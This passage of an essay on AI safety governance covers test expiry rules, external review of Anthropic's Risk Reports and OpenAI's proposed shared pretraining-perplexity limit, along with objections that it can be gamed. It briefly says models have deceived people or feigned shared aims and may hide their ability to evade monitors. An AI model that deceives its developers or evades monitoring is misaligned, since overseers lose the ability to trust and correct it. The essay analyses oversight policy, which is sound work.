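A promise to write "a viable safety case" is also easier for a company to game than a limit on a concrete measurement, according to *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026). Without competent critics, a safety case only explains why the company wants to go ahead. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommended that governments help build up third parties alongside the companies' own work.

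### Expiry dates and old promises

Developers could also put expiry dates on their tests. After that date, a model failing the test would no longer count as evidence that it is safe, and the developer would have to renew or replace the test. Anthropic's policy has no such dates. The nearest example is METR's notice in May 2026 that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, which in effect retired part of its test suite.

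At the recent pace of progress, a test suite stays useful for little longer than METR takes to build its replacement, so testers have to start work on the next suite almost as soon as they begin using the current one. Forecasts of how long a suite will last can be badly wrong, so an expiry rule could depend on an event instead of a fixed date. For example, a suite might expire when any company's model passes half of its tasks.

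The rule must specify what happens if a test expires without a replacement. If nothing happens, a company gains by letting its tests expire. The threshold should count as crossed until a new test shows otherwise, which combines the expiry date with a reversed burden of proof.

Scheduled renewal has drawbacks. Anthropic gave up testing every three months because the schedule favoured frequent tests over good ones, and any deadline for new tests could do the same. Each renewal also gives a company a chance to loosen the threshold's wording. Publishing the reasons for changes helps a little. Anthropic's policy page links to a marked-up copy of each new version, showing exactly which words changed, but the company explained its insider amendment in one paragraph and didn't explain in the policy why it dropped nuclear weapons.

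A more useful rule would require developers to rate their current models under both the old and new wording whenever they change a threshold. When Anthropic reworded its novel-weapons threshold in May 2026, readers could only guess whether its models would have crossed the February version. The company already had the test results, so reporting this would have taken little work.

Retroactive commitments take this further by holding companies to the if-then commitments people would have made several years ago. Someone writing in 2020 might well have said that developers should pause if AI systems started to deceive people or pretended to share their developers' aims. Models have since done these things, or come close. On this view, companies should now pause until safety researchers agree on the right measures and the companies have carried them out. It matters little whether a model strictly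 met the imagined definition, because companies should hold a model back when it looks potentially dangerous.

Asking what people would have promised in 2020 is a good defence against getting used to worrying behaviour. Behaviour that would have alarmed almost everyone then now appears in routine test results, and each new model is only slightly more worrying than the last. But nobody wrote such a promise in 2020, so everyone can imagine one that supports what they already think. Earlier judgement wasn't always better, either. After a year of study, Anthropic decided that its 2023 trigger for self-copying had been too low. A pause that lasts until safety researchers agree also might never end.

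Anthropic and OpenAI published their first frontier safety policies in 2023. Each company could report once a year how its latest models rate against its original policy. The companies wouldn't have to follow the old policies, but they would have to explain publicly why those policies no longer applied.

### Reviewers who can disagree in public

All of these proposals still require someone to judge the evidence. Anthropic mainly uses its Risk Report for this, and the procedure matters because the company writes the report about itself.

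Each report covers all of Anthropic's released models and any internal models that pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than earlier reports described. If Anthropic finds between reports that it is using such a model internally, it has 30 days to publish a separate analysis. For each threat, each report describes what the models can do, which safeguards are running, how much risk remains and whether Anthropic thinks it has crossed a threshold.

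Staff experts draft the report and collect criticism from colleagues and usually from some trusted outsiders. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve it and make the final decision on whether the risk assessment is adequate and on any resulting plans for development or release. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust normally receive the report after that decision. At least 200 employees see the full version.

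In a full external review, the reviewing organisation can't have a financial stake in Anthropic, and the people involved can't have relatives, partners or housemates there. The organisation's survival also shouldn't depend on work from Anthropic and similar companies. Reviewers have to assess whether the report contains enough information, whether its reasoning is sound, where they disagree, and whether the company's redactions hide anything that matters to their disagreements.

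This is much better than asking readers to trust a redacted document, but a review can't block a decision. Reviewers receive the report within a week of the board, after management has made its decision, and the policy doesn't say what happens if they disagree with it. Anthropic hopes to have reviews finished before the board considers a report, and may later require this. For now, reviews are slow. METR's review of the research section appeared 113 days after the date of the models it covered. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, the length of task that models could handle had about doubled by then.

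Reviewers also rely on what the company knows about itself. The February 2026 Risk Report didn't consider the contractor platforms where Anthropic's biology filters had been off for months, because the company hadn't noticed they were off. Someone checking the report's reasoning would have had no reason to ask about those platforms. To find a gap like that, outsiders need access to the systems as well as the report. Anthropic plans to hire a third party about once a year to check whether it followed the main procedures in its policy, but this review would not cover the results.

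Anthropic says it has not promised wider outside review because no established organisations do this work. Williams and Freund reply that a firm promise to hire such organisations would encourage people to set them up.

Outsiders also need to use their access well. Painter worried that companies would publish detailed evaluations that no qualified outsider read. He had noticed that a company's report can easily end up merely exploring what a model can do instead of showing that it is below a threshold. To show that a model is below a threshold, testers have to make tasks harder until it fails. A reviewer should therefore begin by asking which relevant tasks the model failed and how hard the testers tried to help it succeed.

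### A limit that rival developers could share

A careful company may still fall behind its competitors. In November 2026, OpenAI proposed that all the leading developers jointly accept limits based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

A language model reads text in tokens and gives each possible next token a probability. Testers show it text it hasn't seen and record the probability it gave to each token that came next. The loss is the average of −ln(probability), and perplexity is *e* raised to the loss. Both are lower for better models. Suppose a model gives the correct tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. Its loss is (0.69 + 1.39 + 0.69 + 1.39) ÷ 4 = 1.04 and its perplexity is 2.8, as if it were choosing at random among 2.8 equally likely tokens.

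The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on private computer code that OpenAI keeps out of training, and that models began to solve open problems in mathematics once the loss fell to about 0.76. Assuming the usual natural logarithm, those losses correspond to perplexities of 2.7 and 2.1, and the typical probability that a model assigned to the correct token rose from 37 to 47 percent.

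On 22 November, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that most of what AI can do comes from this one process of learning to predict, so progress in prediction is the best guide to what is coming. He expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be, according to a passage quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026). Developers would promise not to cross a limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in monitoring AI, such as a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning.

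This is an if-then commitment triggered by a measurement rather than a dangerous skill. It therefore covers dangers that nobody has thought of and so nobody can test for. The measurement also doesn't saturate the way a quiz does. The loss does have a lower limit, because text is never fully predictable, but nobody knows what that limit is.

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, adopted the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they called perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ" and wanted developers to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each limit. They didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that ignored it.

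Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the disclosure and published Anthropic's own loss curve. He called loss an excellent research tool but said it had three drawbacks as a limit.

His main objection is that loss measures only pretraining and misses what reinforcement learning adds. According to his figures, reported in 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of overall capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's own graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost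 three years apart.

Kaplan's second objection is that a company can make a model's loss look worse while barely reducing what the model can do. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme case of a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. It gives some correct tokens a probability of zero, so its perplexity is infinite. A subtler version would also work. If a model with a loss of 0.70 were changed to give just 1 percent of the correct tokens a probability of one in a million, the loss on each of those tokens would be 13.8, and the average would rise to 0.83. That would more than cancel an improvement from 0.76 to 0.70, though the model would keep nearly all of its useful ability. Auditors could catch this by reading the training code and data, or by briefly retraining the model to recover the hidden ability.

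His third objection is that a cap on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be more dangerous. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to recent incidents.

Companies also measure loss in different ways. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, explains that each company uses its own data, so only the shapes of the two curves are comparable. The companies also split text into tokens differently. If two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 900, one that splits it into 1,200 tokens scores 0.75 per token and one that splits it into 1,500 scores 0.60. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI, so an unadjusted limit on loss per token would stop Anthropic sooner. This objection is the easiest to meet. Testers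 can divide the total loss by the number of characters instead, and Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily make a shared set of test data.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov studied reasoning models whose weights anyone can download. Among models with equally good pretraining, capability rose 52 percent as fast as it did at the open-weight frontier (95 percent confidence interval, 35 to 75 percent). If the same is true of the leading companies, a cap on pretraining would at most halve the pace of progress, and a year's progress would take about 23 months. Ivanov isn't sure that the result transfers, particularly if companies respond to a cap by putting all their effort into the later stages of training.

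Larsen and colleagues add that researchers would keep discovering better training methods while the cap stopped companies from using them. Progress could then jump if the cap ended or someone stole the methods. They still favour the proposal because it would gain time and establish a standard that companies could improve. In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman prefers caps on computing power, or delays before companies use new models, because limits on individual models let research continue.

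Besides loss, Kaplan would track a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. The Rupture Brief notes that he also raised the idea of embedding evaluators in the companies, a check that both OpenAI essays left out. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) similarly thinks that AI's share of development work and progress in monitoring deserve at least as much attention as performance.

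Kaplan is right that loss alone would be a poor limit, but his alternatives have the weaknesses that made people look for a new measure. Indexes of ability are built from benchmarks that saturate, a model may hide its skill at evading monitors, and Anthropic and METR spent months trying to decide whether the pace of research had doubled. Perplexity is probably best used as one of several triggers, with developers required to provide evidence of safety as soon as a model reaches any of them. If a company gamed its loss, its model could still trigger that requirement by reaching the limit on overall ability.

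A shared limit could also trigger some of Anthropic's existing promises. Its policy says that if all competitors with models past its research threshold can show that they have contained the risk of catastrophe, Anthropic will match them and delay its own work until it can do the same. It makes a similar promise for when it has a clear lead. Both promises depend on strong evidence about rivals, which companies rarely have. Outside checks on a shared limit could supply that evidence, but one competitor that couldn't show it had contained the risk would release Anthropic from the first promise.

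### Precise or broad?

Precise thresholds go out of date quickly. Anthropic's sixfold buffer lasted thirteen months, and OpenAI retired CVE-Bench within seven months of using it to rate a model High. A broad threshold, such as whether a model can "significantly help" a novice, can stay in force for years because its meaning doesn't depend on any particular test.

But people can more easily tell when a company has broken a precise rule than a vague one. Anthropic could admit in 2024 that its tests were three days late only because its policy had set a three-month deadline. A requirement to make a "strong argument" sets no such deadline, and it would be hard to show that an argument wasn't strong.

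A policy can describe the danger broadly and keep that description fixed, then attach precise tests that everyone expects to replace within a year. When a test lapses, the safeguards apply until there is a new one. The developer would then have a good reason to pay for better tests, because it would have to apply the safeguards whenever its testers fell behind.

The rule for what happens when a test lapses is the part of an if-then commitment most likely to be weakened, because following it is what makes the commitment expensive. A company that controls its own policy can rewrite that rule too. At Anthropic, the board approves such changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The Trust can reject a proposed outside reviewer, but the board can weaken the policy without the Trust's consent.
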